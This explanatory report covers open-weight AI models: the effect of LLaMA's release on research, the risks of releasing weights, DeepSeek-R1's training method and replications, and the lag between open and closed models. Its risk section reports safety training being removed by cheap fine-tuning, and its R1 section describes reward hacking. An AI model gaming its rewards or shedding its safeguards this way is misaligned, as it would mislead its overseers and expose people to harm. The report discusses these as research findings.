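A long list of projects does not show that releasing LLaMA caused more research, because the same people might otherwise have worked on other models. Habibi tested whether the release had this effect using data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. GitHub counts each user's contributions, which are mostly changes to code but also include reviews and proposed changes. These counts are available weekly, whereas papers and patents appear months or years after the work.

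Habibi compared two groups. The first consisted of about 6,400 people who had contributed code for papers on language models. The second, a control group of about 4,800, had contributed to 20 popular projects outside AI, such as a game engine and a home automation program. Habibi excluded Meta's employees. The study covers 21 weeks and measures each person's activity relative to their own average before the release:

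relative change = (contributions this week − earlier average) / earlier average

Someone who goes from four contributions a week to ten has a relative change of (10 − 4) / 4 = 1.5, or 150%. Habibi then subtracted the change in the control group. If language-model researchers' contributions rose by an average of 150% and the control group's by 30%, the estimated effect would be 120 percentage points.

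In the first week after the release, language-model researchers contributed significantly less than before. Habibi suggests that they had put their own projects aside to try the new model. Their activity then rose for several weeks and levelled off. The size of the estimated increase depends on the method:

| Habibi's comparison, leaving out the first week | Estimated rise |
|---|---|
| Weekly data, basic comparison | 120% |
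| Weekly data, allowing each group its own steady trend | 134% |
| Weekly data, weighting the controls to match earlier activity | 111% |
| Daily data up to the day before GPT-4's release | 34% |
| The same daily data, allowing each group its own steady trend | 62% |

Habibi summarises the results as a rise of 40 to 140%, although the lowest estimate is 34%. In the basic weekly comparison, activity rose by 135% among academics and 89% among industry researchers.

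The language-model researchers were already becoming more active relative to the controls before LLaMA appeared, so a basic comparison could have attributed to LLaMA growth that would have happened anyway. Habibi adjusted for this by allowing each group its own straight-line trend and by giving more weight to controls whose earlier activity resembled the researchers'. Both adjustments left a large increase. However, they would not fully correct for growth that sped up around the same time for other reasons, and interest in language models was growing quickly after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

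OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than three weeks after LLaMA. To separate their effects, Habibi repeated the analysis with daily data from 30 days before LLaMA's release to the day before GPT-4's. The increase was smaller but still statistically significant. The daily data also showed no jump after GPT-4 came out. This is good evidence that GPT-4 did not cause the initial rise, but the estimate leaves out the first week after LLaMA's release, so it uses only about ten days of activity.

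On 1 March, OpenAI let other programs use the model behind ChatGPT, at a tenth of the price of its previous model. The effect of this release is harder to rule out because it came during the week that Habibi excluded, so every later day in the study followed both releases. Some of the extra activity could have come from researchers building on a cheap closed model.

The percentages may also exaggerate how much more work people did. Habibi's measure gives everyone equal weight, so a large relative change in a nearly inactive account can dominate the average. If one person goes from 0.1 contributions a week to 0.5, a rise of 400%, while another stays at 20, the average rise is 200%, but their combined output grows by only 2%. When Habibi used raw counts instead, language-model researchers made 0.78 more contributions a week than expected. Another analysis of the counts gave 1.133. If this is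 a ratio, which Habibi does not specify, it means a rise of 13%.

The choice of researchers may also have added to the effect. Habibi collected the list of papers in January 2024, so the researchers may include some who started working on language models only after LLaMA's release. They would probably have become more active in 2023 whatever had drawn them to the subject.

Public code shows more directly what others could build on, but it rose less. The estimated rise is 0.37, but Habibi gives no unit, so this could mean 37% or 0.37 extra code changes a week. The rise was clear among academics but not statistically significant among industry researchers. Companies may have used LLaMA less, or mainly for private projects.

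Habibi acknowledges that these data cannot support strong causal claims, partly because they do not show who used LLaMA. The release probably increased research somewhat, since the rise appears in every version of the analysis and many projects visibly built on the model. The size of the increase is much less certain, and the headline range of 40 to 140% does not measure the rise in useful work.

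### A single gain or faster growth

A release that replaces an open model with a better one raises the level of the technology once. Habibi argues that if the release also leads people to do more research, it could raise the growth rate.

A release that speeds up later progress can take years to overtake one that gives a one-time gain. Suppose the best open model scores 100 and improves by 10 points a year. A release that adds 5 points once, without changing the rate, leads to a score of 115 after one year and 135 after three. A release that adds nothing at first but raises the rate to 12 points a year leads to 112 after one year and 136 after three. The second release produces the higher score only after two and a half years.

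Habibi's data cover only about three months after the release and measure researchers' activity rather than the quality of models, so they can't show whether the release had a lasting effect on the technology's growth. Activity rose to a higher level and stayed there during the study. If it stayed high for years and the extra work was useful, the technology could grow faster. But researchers may have rushed to try the obvious ideas and then slowed down after the study ended. More code can also mean that hundreds of people are doing similar things to the same model.

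Companies' incentives limit how much a release can advance the frontier. Habibi examined 86 leading language models and found that developers were less likely to release a model that was far ahead of the best open one. For every 10 points of lead on a general knowledge test scored out of 100, the chance of release fell by 10 or 11 percentage points. Outsiders are therefore most likely to receive models about as capable as the open ones they already have.

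Habibi's theory could also explain why Meta released LLaMA while most start-ups keep their models closed. A start-up with few products needs to sell access to its model now, while a large company with many products can earn more later if outsiders improve the model for free. But a company that owned nearly every use of the technology would gain little from outside help. After accounting for a model's lead, Habibi found that Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely than other companies to release it.

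### How much science relies on open models

Surveys of published papers cover far more research than Habibi's study, but they show which models people used, not whether a release caused the work. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* analysed half a million papers and found that 78% of the models scientists adopted from 2019 onwards were open.

This figure partly reflects what was available. Of the 1,629 models the study catalogued, 48% had open weights, 8.6% were available with restrictions, and the rest were unreleased or poorly documented. Open models therefore made up about 85% of those that outsiders were known to be able to use. Nearly three-quarters of the models adopted in 2024 were also small, with fewer than a billion weights, and nearly half analysed images. Scientists have little reason to pay for a large language model for work such as counting cells in microscope pictures.

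The figures on customisation are better evidence that weights matter. Scientists fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model in 40% of open-model adoptions, compared with 18% of closed-model adoptions. Some of this gap exists because people who plan to modify a model choose an open one, but that choice also suggests they value having the weights.

Scientists' use of closed models without modification grew by 423% a year between 2020 and 2023, compared with 24% for open models. Over those three years, use of closed models rose 143-fold from a very small base, while use of open models nearly doubled. Much of the growth came from language models with more than 100 billion weights, which few laboratories could run themselves. Convenience and quality can matter more to researchers than being able to modify a model.

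Open language models are more prominent in AI research itself. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 5,900 papers accepted at eight leading conferences from 2022 to 2024. The LLaMA family of models was used most often. Only about 13% of the papers focused on pre-training, and most of the others studied how to adapt or run finished models. Among the roughly one in six papers that reported how many graphics processors they used, the median was four. Researchers working at that scale could experiment on a LLaMA model even though they could not have built one.

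### The case against release

Released weights give the same freedom to people who want to cause harm. Kapoor and colleagues report that people have used open image models to make vast numbers of sexual images of real people without their consent. Making such images used to take skill with photo-editing software. Once someone has fine-tuned a model for the purpose and shared it, a beginner can make them on a phone or laptop. The same technique lets a model learn a particular dog or a particular person's face from a few photographs.

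Language models have a similar problem. Developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to remove the safety training from Meta's largest LLaMA 2 chat model for less than $200. According to Tse and colleagues, attackers don't have to collect harmful examples for this training, because they can often get the original model to write them. Running and altering the largest models still takes expensive equipment, but one capable team can publish an unsafe version for everyone else. Even fine-tuning for innocent purposes can weaken a model's safeguards.

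Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo than adding defences after training. Bengio and colleagues report that it prevents harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively, though it may also remove useful abilities. A user can still give the model the missing information in a prompt.

The developer has few options if someone discovers a serious danger after the weights are released. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone with a copy can keep using and sharing it. If the developer publishes a safer version, nobody has to switch to it. With a closed model, the company can correct the fault for every user at once and close the accounts of those who abuse it.

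### Compared with what?

Supporters of release reply that critics should measure marginal risk, which is the harm people could do with a released model that they couldn't already do without it. An open model that explains how a disease spreads adds little danger if an encyclopedia contains the same explanation. Closed models are not a perfectly safe alternative either, since researchers have removed their safeguards using the fine-tuning services that developers sell.

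Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure. An assessor identifies who might cause a particular harm and how, establishes the existing risk and defences, and looks for evidence that open models increase that risk. The assessor then considers how easily society could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the assessment. Kapoor and colleagues applied this procedure to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six incomplete, meaning that those studies had not demonstrated an added risk, though one might still exist.

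Their own conclusions in early 2024 varied by type of harm. They judged the marginal risk of sexual images to be considerable and saw few good defences. They judged it to be low for finding flaws in software, because they knew of no attackers who had succeeded with open models and because defenders could use the same tools. They noted that this conclusion depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools.

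In the same year, a US government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended preparing to act if models became more capable, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). In *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), Eiras, Petrov and colleagues went further, arguing that the benefits of openness outweigh the risks. They wanted laws to punish misuse without making developers liable for it, but accepted that it is a disadvantage that developers cannot withdraw a model once it is released.

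The judgement about software flaws now looks dated. In late September 2026, Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released by Z.AI in August, poses a major risk of cyberattacks. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, contrasts this with the view of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models. Both companies have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to people who run models of either kind. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls the amount of added risk unclear.

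Using marginal risk to decide what to release also has a weakness, because small increases compound. If each of ten new models raises the risk of some harm by 5% compared with the models already available, the risk ends up 63% higher (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), though better defences could offset some of the increase. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) argues that companies or regulators must first set a fixed limit on the total risk they will tolerate. Without one, every developer after the first can justify a release by pointing out that a similar model is already public.

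Tse and colleagues recommend releasing risky models in stages, because a developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. Their example is GLM-5.3, the model Anthropic warned about. Z.AI first let selected security partners test it under controlled conditions, then offered it through a paid service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

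## How the release of DeepSeek-R1 spread a training method

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 on 12 September 2024, the same day the company let customers use an early version, o1-preview. OpenAI tested the models on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students. With one attempt at each question, its earlier model GPT-4o got 9.3% right, o1-preview got 44.6% and o1 got 74.4%.

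Competitors learned from the announcement that OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason before answering, and that its accuracy rose smoothly with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. But OpenAI did not name the algorithm or describe the training problems. It also showed users only a summary of o1's raw reasoning, which made it harder for competitors to train their own models on that reasoning. OpenAI gave "competitive advantage" as one reason for hiding the full text.

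Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek supplied much of the missing information by releasing the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, and a paper on how it had trained the model. It did not release the training data.

### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a model a reward, so the difficulty is deciding which attempts to reward. Chatbot developers often train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, but the chatbot can learn to exploit that model's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training run in which the predicted helpfulness of the model's answers kept rising while its results on programming problems got worse.

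To train reasoning, DeepSeek used problems whose answers an ordinary program can check. In mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. In programming, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. This method is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Nobody has to grade the model's individual steps or write out solutions for it to copy.

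DeepSeek collected 26,000 mathematics questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 17,000 programming contest problems and 15,000 logic problems. It left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to check them. Creative writing is also hard to check reliably, so R1's training for such tasks relied more on human-made examples and on models that predict preferences.

### Comparing answers to the same question

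The algorithm that turned these rewards into changes in the weights was older than o1. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it in February 2024 as group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question (16 in R1's training), and GRPO scores each answer against the others:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

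Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the two correct answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely.

If only the first answer is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer's advantage rises to 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58. A rare success therefore has a larger effect than a common one. If all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

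GRPO also limits how much the model can change at once. For each answer, it calculates

ratio = probability under the updated model / probability under the model that wrote the answer

and training tries to maximise

average over the group of [the smaller of (ratio × advantage) and (limited ratio × advantage)] − drift penalty

The limited ratio stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where the developer chooses ε. With ε = 0.2 and an advantage of +1, raising the ratio from 1 to 1.2 improves the total, but raising it further to 1.5 adds nothing. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set ε to 10, a very loose limit, because it had found that a tight limit blocked useful learning. A loose limit can make training unstable, however. The drift penalty grows as the model moves away from a reference copy of itself.

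GRPO is a simpler version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm. PPO usually needs a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate the reward an unfinished answer will earn. This network takes up a lot of memory, and the reward is especially hard to estimate for reasoning models, whose answers may switch to a different approach halfway through. GRPO replaces the network's estimate with the mean reward of a group of answers.

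GRPO uses less memory than PPO but does not necessarily produce better models. When DeepSeek compared them on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting but nearly as well after tuning.

### What DeepSeek built and published

DeepSeek first applied this training to V3-Base, its pre-trained model, without showing it any worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 over 10,400 training steps. The first version of the paper gave the final score as 71.0%. R1-Zero's answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. The word "wait" hardly appeared in its reasoning early in training but became common after step 8,000.

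R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek had people and its V3 model rewrite some of this reasoning in a more conversational style, and fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand of the results. It then trained the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning and used it to produce about 600,000 correct reasoning examples. DeepSeek added 200,000 examples of other tasks, fine-tuned V3-Base on both sets, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

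R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.2% for the December version of o1. DeepSeek says the computing for R1-Zero and R1 cost $294,000, not including the pre-training of V3-Base.

The release included the weights of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models. DeepSeek also described two approaches that had failed, which researchers seldom do. One rewarded individual steps of reasoning, and the other searched through possible solutions much as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, searches through moves. DeepSeek cautioned that these failures did not prove either approach hopeless.

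The journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, came out in September 2025 with samples of the training data. Before then, other teams had to assemble their own data and work out many settings themselves.

DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it denies adding any on purpose. To test whether the method depends on earlier exposure to a reasoning model, DeepSeek also applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released a month before o1-preview. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, while Alibaba's own fine-tuned version scored 7.9%. The method can therefore work without o1's reasoning to copy, although the test doesn't show how much V3-Base gained from OpenAI's answers.

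### Training on R1's reasoning

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to reproduce R1. Many teams took the quickest route and distilled R1. They fine-tuned a smaller model on records of R1's reasoning, called traces, after discarding most of the traces with wrong answers.

The models below all have about 32 billion weights and started from versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. "Base" means the pre-trained model, and "Instruct" means a version that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions.

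| Project | Training examples | Starting version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 817 | Instruct | 57.1% |
| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | Instruct | 56.7% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 16,700 | Instruct | 63.3% |
| Light-R1 | 76,000, then 3,600 harder ones | Instruct | 73.0% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | Instruct | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek's own distilled model | 800,000 | Base | 72.6% |
| AM | 1.4 million | Base | 72.7% |

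Small datasets saved computing time during the final training, but choosing the examples took a lot of work. AM used about 1,700 times as many examples as LIMO and scored less than 16 points higher. But LIMO's team chose its 817 problems from tens of millions and took solutions from human experts and several models, including R1. Light-R1's team began with a million problems and kept those that a small model usually got wrong.

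Light-R1 matched DeepSeek's distilled model on the AIME 2024 mathematics test with a tenth as many training examples. Their scores differed by 0.4 points, which is about an eighth of a question on a 30-question test. The comparison favours Light-R1 because it trained only on mathematics, while DeepSeek's examples also covered programming, science, writing and other tasks. Light-R1 also started from the stronger Instruct version.

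The starting model made a large difference. A model with 7 billion weights that OpenThoughts trained on the same data scored 31.3%, compared with 68.0% for the larger model. This suggests that training on the traces mostly helped models make better use of abilities they already had.

Outside teams were less successful with these smaller models. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model scored 55.5%, while the best of the four similar replications, Open-R1, scored 36.7%. Both started from versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the starting model probably explains little of the gap. DeepSeek's unpublished data may have been better, or DeepSeek may have trained the model more effectively. A large dataset was not enough by itself, since the Synthetic-1 project used 894,000 examples and reached only 30.0%.

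### Repeating the reinforcement learning

Other teams followed the paper's method of rewarding a base model for correct answers, instead of copying R1's reasoning. DeepSeek had tried this with Qwen2.5-32B-Base and reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. Zhang and colleagues list five other projects that started from the same model, and all of them scored higher, by margins ranging from slight to large. Open-Reasoner-Zero reached 48.1% with PPO, which is further evidence that GRPO was not essential. ByteDance's DAPO reached 50.0% with only 17,000 problems, and VAPO reached 60.4%.

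Some of these teams found and fixed weaknesses in GRPO. DAPO skips questions that the model always or never gets right, because they provide no training signal. It also corrects a length bias in the original formula, which spreads each answer's advantage evenly over its tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 receives −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less strongly than short ones, which could lead a model to write long, rambling answers to problems it can't solve.

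A variant called Dr. GRPO removes this bias. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the many variants differ little in theory, though some made training more stable.

These projects also showed that one of DeepSeek's warnings did not hold for every small model. DeepSeek had tried reinforcement learning on two of its own smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion weights, and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. But two outside teams trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, and their models scored 36.7% and 43.3% on AIME.

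A third group of projects combined the two approaches by applying reinforcement learning to the distilled models DeepSeek had released. DeepScaleR raised the smallest model's score from 28.9% to 43.1%. Skywork-OR1 raised the 32B model's score from 72.6% to 79.7%, almost the same score as R1, which has about 20 times as many weights.

| What the team used from DeepSeek | Example with a 32B Qwen model | AIME 2024 |
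|---|---|---|
| The published method | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 48.1% |
| The published method, with later improvements | VAPO | 60.4% |
| R1's reasoning traces | Light-R1 | 73.0% |
| A distilled model's weights and the published method | Skywork-OR1 | 79.7% |

At this size, open weights helped other teams more than the paper did. Anyone could use R1 to generate traces, and training on those traces gave better results than the method alone. The highest score in the table required both the open weights and the method.

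R1's training method spread so quickly partly because Alibaba had already released good models, called Qwen, for people to train. All eight outside projects that Zhang and colleagues list for fine-tuning on traces started from Qwen models. So did 14 of the 15 they list for reinforcement learning, counting distilled models built on Qwen. The exception was the phone maker Xiaomi, which pre-trained its own 7B model and reached 56.4%. The method therefore doesn't require Qwen, but most of these teams could not have pre-trained a comparable model themselves.

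### Where distillation weakens

DeepSeek fine-tuned its six distilled models on the same 800,000 examples, so their scores show how the benefit varies with model size. The mathematics problems in MATH-500 are mostly easier than those in AIME, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
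| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| R1, 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

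The smallest model's score was 86% of R1's on MATH-500, but only 36% of R1's on AIME and 26% on LiveCodeBench. It easily beat GPT-4o at mathematics but lost to it at science and programming. It scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four options would score 25%.

Most of the improvement from increasing model size occurs by 14 billion weights. Going from 14 to 32 billion adds 2.9 points on AIME, which is less than one question, and three to four points on the science and programming tests.

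DeepSeek argued that small models learn more from a stronger model's answers than from their own attempts. Its 32B model trained on R1's answers scored 25.6 points higher on AIME than the same base model trained with reinforcement learning. VAPO, a later reinforcement learning method, cut that gap to about 12 points. Training on a stronger model's answers still worked better in these projects, but by less than DeepSeek's experiment had suggested.

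### Beyond mathematics

Reinforcement learning of this kind can be used on any task for which someone can write a scoring program. Zhang and colleagues describe several early attempts:

- SWE-RL trains a model to repair software. It rewards a repair for resembling the one that programmers actually adopted, so a correct repair written differently may score badly.
- RAG-RL trains a model to answer questions from several retrieved documents. It rewards correct answers, relevant citations and proper formatting.
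- MT-R1-Zero trains a model to translate, using a mixture of fixed rules and a measure of translation quality.
- RL-Poet rewards a small model for avoiding repetition and writing four-line verses with suitable line lengths. None of these rewards measures whether a poem is any good.

At least one similar project came before R1. RLSF, which Zhang and colleagues include among such projects, uses chemistry software to check a model's answers and dates from 2024.

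By December 2025, researchers were also using GRPO to train agents that search for information over several steps. Training these agents was harder than training a model to answer a single question, and *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) examines why it can break down.

OpenAI had already shown that a reasoning model, o1, could do better than GPT-4o on questions with images. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions that include pictures, o1 scored 78.2% and GPT-4o scored 69.1%. On MathVista, which tests mathematics with diagrams and charts, o1 scored 73.9% and GPT-4o scored 63.8%. These gains of about 10 points were much smaller than the gain on AIME, and the two models may differ in more than their reasoning training.

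The method is harder to apply to longer tasks because their results take longer to check. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing each attempt took too long. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, R1 solved 49.2%, compared with 42.0% for V3, the chatbot built on the same base model. On the AIME math competition, where checking an answer is almost instant, R1 scored twice as high as V3. R1 also could not use tools such as search engines or calculators, but DeepSeek expected to fix that soon because tool use is fairly easy to turn into a training task. Agents that operate a computer probably face the same delay as software engineering, because they may take many steps before a program can check whether they succeeded.

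### Which early results held up

The heavy reliance on Qwen later raised doubts about some replications. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues trained models with rewards that didn't favor correct answers, including random rewards and rewards for wrong answers. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved a great deal, while Llama 3 and Ai2's OLMo 2 improved less. A random reward carries no information about which answers are correct, so the improvement must have come from something the model had already learned.

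One possibility is that Qwen's training data contained the test questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) tested this by giving models only the beginning of a test question and measuring how well they could complete it. After training on wrong rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got better at this, which suggests the training brought out memorised material. Llama and OLMo models did not improve. The newer Qwen3-8B scored substantially higher on six tests after the same kind of training, but showed weaker signs of memorisation.

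Test questions also got into training data through the datasets that teams shared. Light-R1's developers found questions from MATH-500 in several open collections, including those of OpenThoughts and Open-R1. Of the outside projects that trained on traces, only Light-R1 and LIMO explicitly reported removing test questions properly. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematics texts from its pre-training data to avoid this problem, but admits that its method could not catch reworded questions.

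The 2025 AIME gives a cleaner comparison because it took place in February 2025, after Alibaba released Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek released R1. R1 scored 75% on it, about five points lower than on the 2024 exam, and o1 scored 80%. Leaked questions therefore don't fully explain R1's ability in mathematics.

The replications' scores fell more. The six 32B models with scores for both years dropped by between 7 and 19 points. OpenThoughts fell from 68.0% to 49.3%, LIMO from 57.1% to 44.5%, and Light-R1 from 73.0% to 64.3%. Contamination could explain part of this, though the 2025 questions may also have been harder for these models. Open-R1's 7B model gained three points. Even the lower scores are several times GPT-4o's 9.3% on the 2024 exam, so the replications produced models that were much better at mathematics.

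Claims that training on mathematics also improves a model's performance in other subjects need a different check. Models trained this way learn to put their final answer in a box, where a marking program can find it. If the program previously missed correct answers because they were in the wrong place, a model's score could rise without its reasoning improving. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) investigates how much of the apparent gain in other subjects comes from this.

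The experiments with wrong rewards undermine studies that used only Qwen models to show that a new reward or algorithm works, but they do not show that correct rewards are useless for other models. Xiaomi got a large improvement with its own base model, as did DeepSeek with V3-Base, and R1's traces worked nearly as well on Llama as on Qwen.

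## How long a lead lasts, and whether spread speeds up the leaders

DeepSeek released R1 130 days (4.3 months) after OpenAI released o1-preview, and one way of measuring OpenAI's lead over open-weight models uses that gap. Another gives a lead of 8.5 months. Estimates for 2026 range from about three to ten months, mostly because researchers measure different things.

### Starting and stopping the clock

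To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, researchers pick a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions, and set score thresholds, often five percentage points apart. The lag at each threshold is the time between when a closed model first reaches it and when an open-weight model first does.

Suppose closed models first pass 50% in January, 60% in April and 70% in July, while open models pass 50% in June and 60% in October. The lags for the first two thresholds are five and six months. The lag for 70% is not yet known because open models have not passed that threshold.

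Completed lags between closed models and the open models that matched them show how long ago closed models were as good as today's best open ones. Most people would rather know when open models will match today's best closed model, but that lag has not ended. Averaging the lags that began recently does not help, because any that have already ended must have been short.

Extending the trend is risky too. In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) drew a line through the shrinking lag on one popular index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin doubted the result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

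### Two answers for o1

The 4.3-month figure comes from individual score thresholds on several benchmarks. The first model to cross them was o1-preview, and the first open model to do so was R1.

The 8.5-month figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) chose a set of benchmarks for each era of language models, set the era's best result on each to 100, and averaged each model's scores. R1 still scored 12.1 points below o1 on this measure. DeepSeek closed the gap with an updated R1 in May 2025.

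A third measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, and it partly supports both answers. In Epoch AI's data, R1 scored 139.7, above o1-preview's 135.8 but below the 142.7 of the full o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. No open model passed the full o1 until Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 in July 2025.

| Closed model | Open model that matched it | Measure | Lag |
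|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | R1, January 2025 | Individual thresholds | 4.3 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | R1, January 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.3 months |
| o1, counted from September 2024 | Updated R1, May 2025 | SemiAnalysis average | 8.5 months |
| o1, December 2024 | Qwen3, July 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7.2 months |

The measured length of a lead depends as much on the starting date as on the tests. If SemiAnalysis had counted from the December release, it would have gotten 5.3 months. The claim that DeepSeek matched o1 in four months is true of the preview on many tests, but not of the finished model on the broader measures.

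### How strict a match must be

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. Its estimate for January to May 2026 was four months. For each day in that period, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times using random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

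The measured lag for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 depends on the rule used. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 158.6 on 5 March, so Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind under the strict rule. If a difference of 1.2 points is too small to count, the lag is measured from GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7 on 23 April, and is 2.8 months.

The strict rule also fits the size of the gap better. Open models trailed by an average of 8 points in early 2026, and the best score had been rising by 14 points a year since o1-preview. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

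A lag can also come from the length of the tasks that models complete. The evaluation group METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model finishes half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, which can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. The lag is therefore

doubling time × log₂(ratio of lengths) = 5.5 × 0.8 = 4.4 months

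### Public and private benchmarks

Developers can download a public benchmark and train on its questions or similar ones, whereas the organisers of a private benchmark keep its questions secret. In spring 2026, a comparison of 17 benchmarks found a lag of roughly four to six months on the nine public ones and eight to ten months on the eight private ones.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a similar difference for a single model. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's set, which included private benchmarks, it was similar to GPT-5, then eight months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, so it could not have picked those that made DeepSeek look weak.

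To combine the tests, CAISI treated models like students sitting an exam. Its statistical model estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI rates models' ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400) ≈ 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

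Much of the difference between CAISI's estimate of eight months and Epoch AI's estimate of four comes from which model each organisation counted as the best open one. DeepSeek V4, the model CAISI used, scored 149.2 on Epoch AI's index, just below GPT-5's 150.0, so it was also more than eight months behind by Epoch AI's measure. Kimi K2.6, another open model released the same week, scored 151.0.

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a public test of graduate-level science, the same as Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private test of translating code between programming languages, it scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

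Training aimed at popular benchmarks probably explains much of this pattern, and it need not involve cheating. *GLM-5.3*, an article in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, says that many companies buy training data for benchmarks where they are behind. It adds that Z.AI has a particular reason to care about these scores because they directly affect its share price. If closed developers have more data from real customers and worry less about benchmarks, the gap in everyday work could be larger than even private tests suggest.

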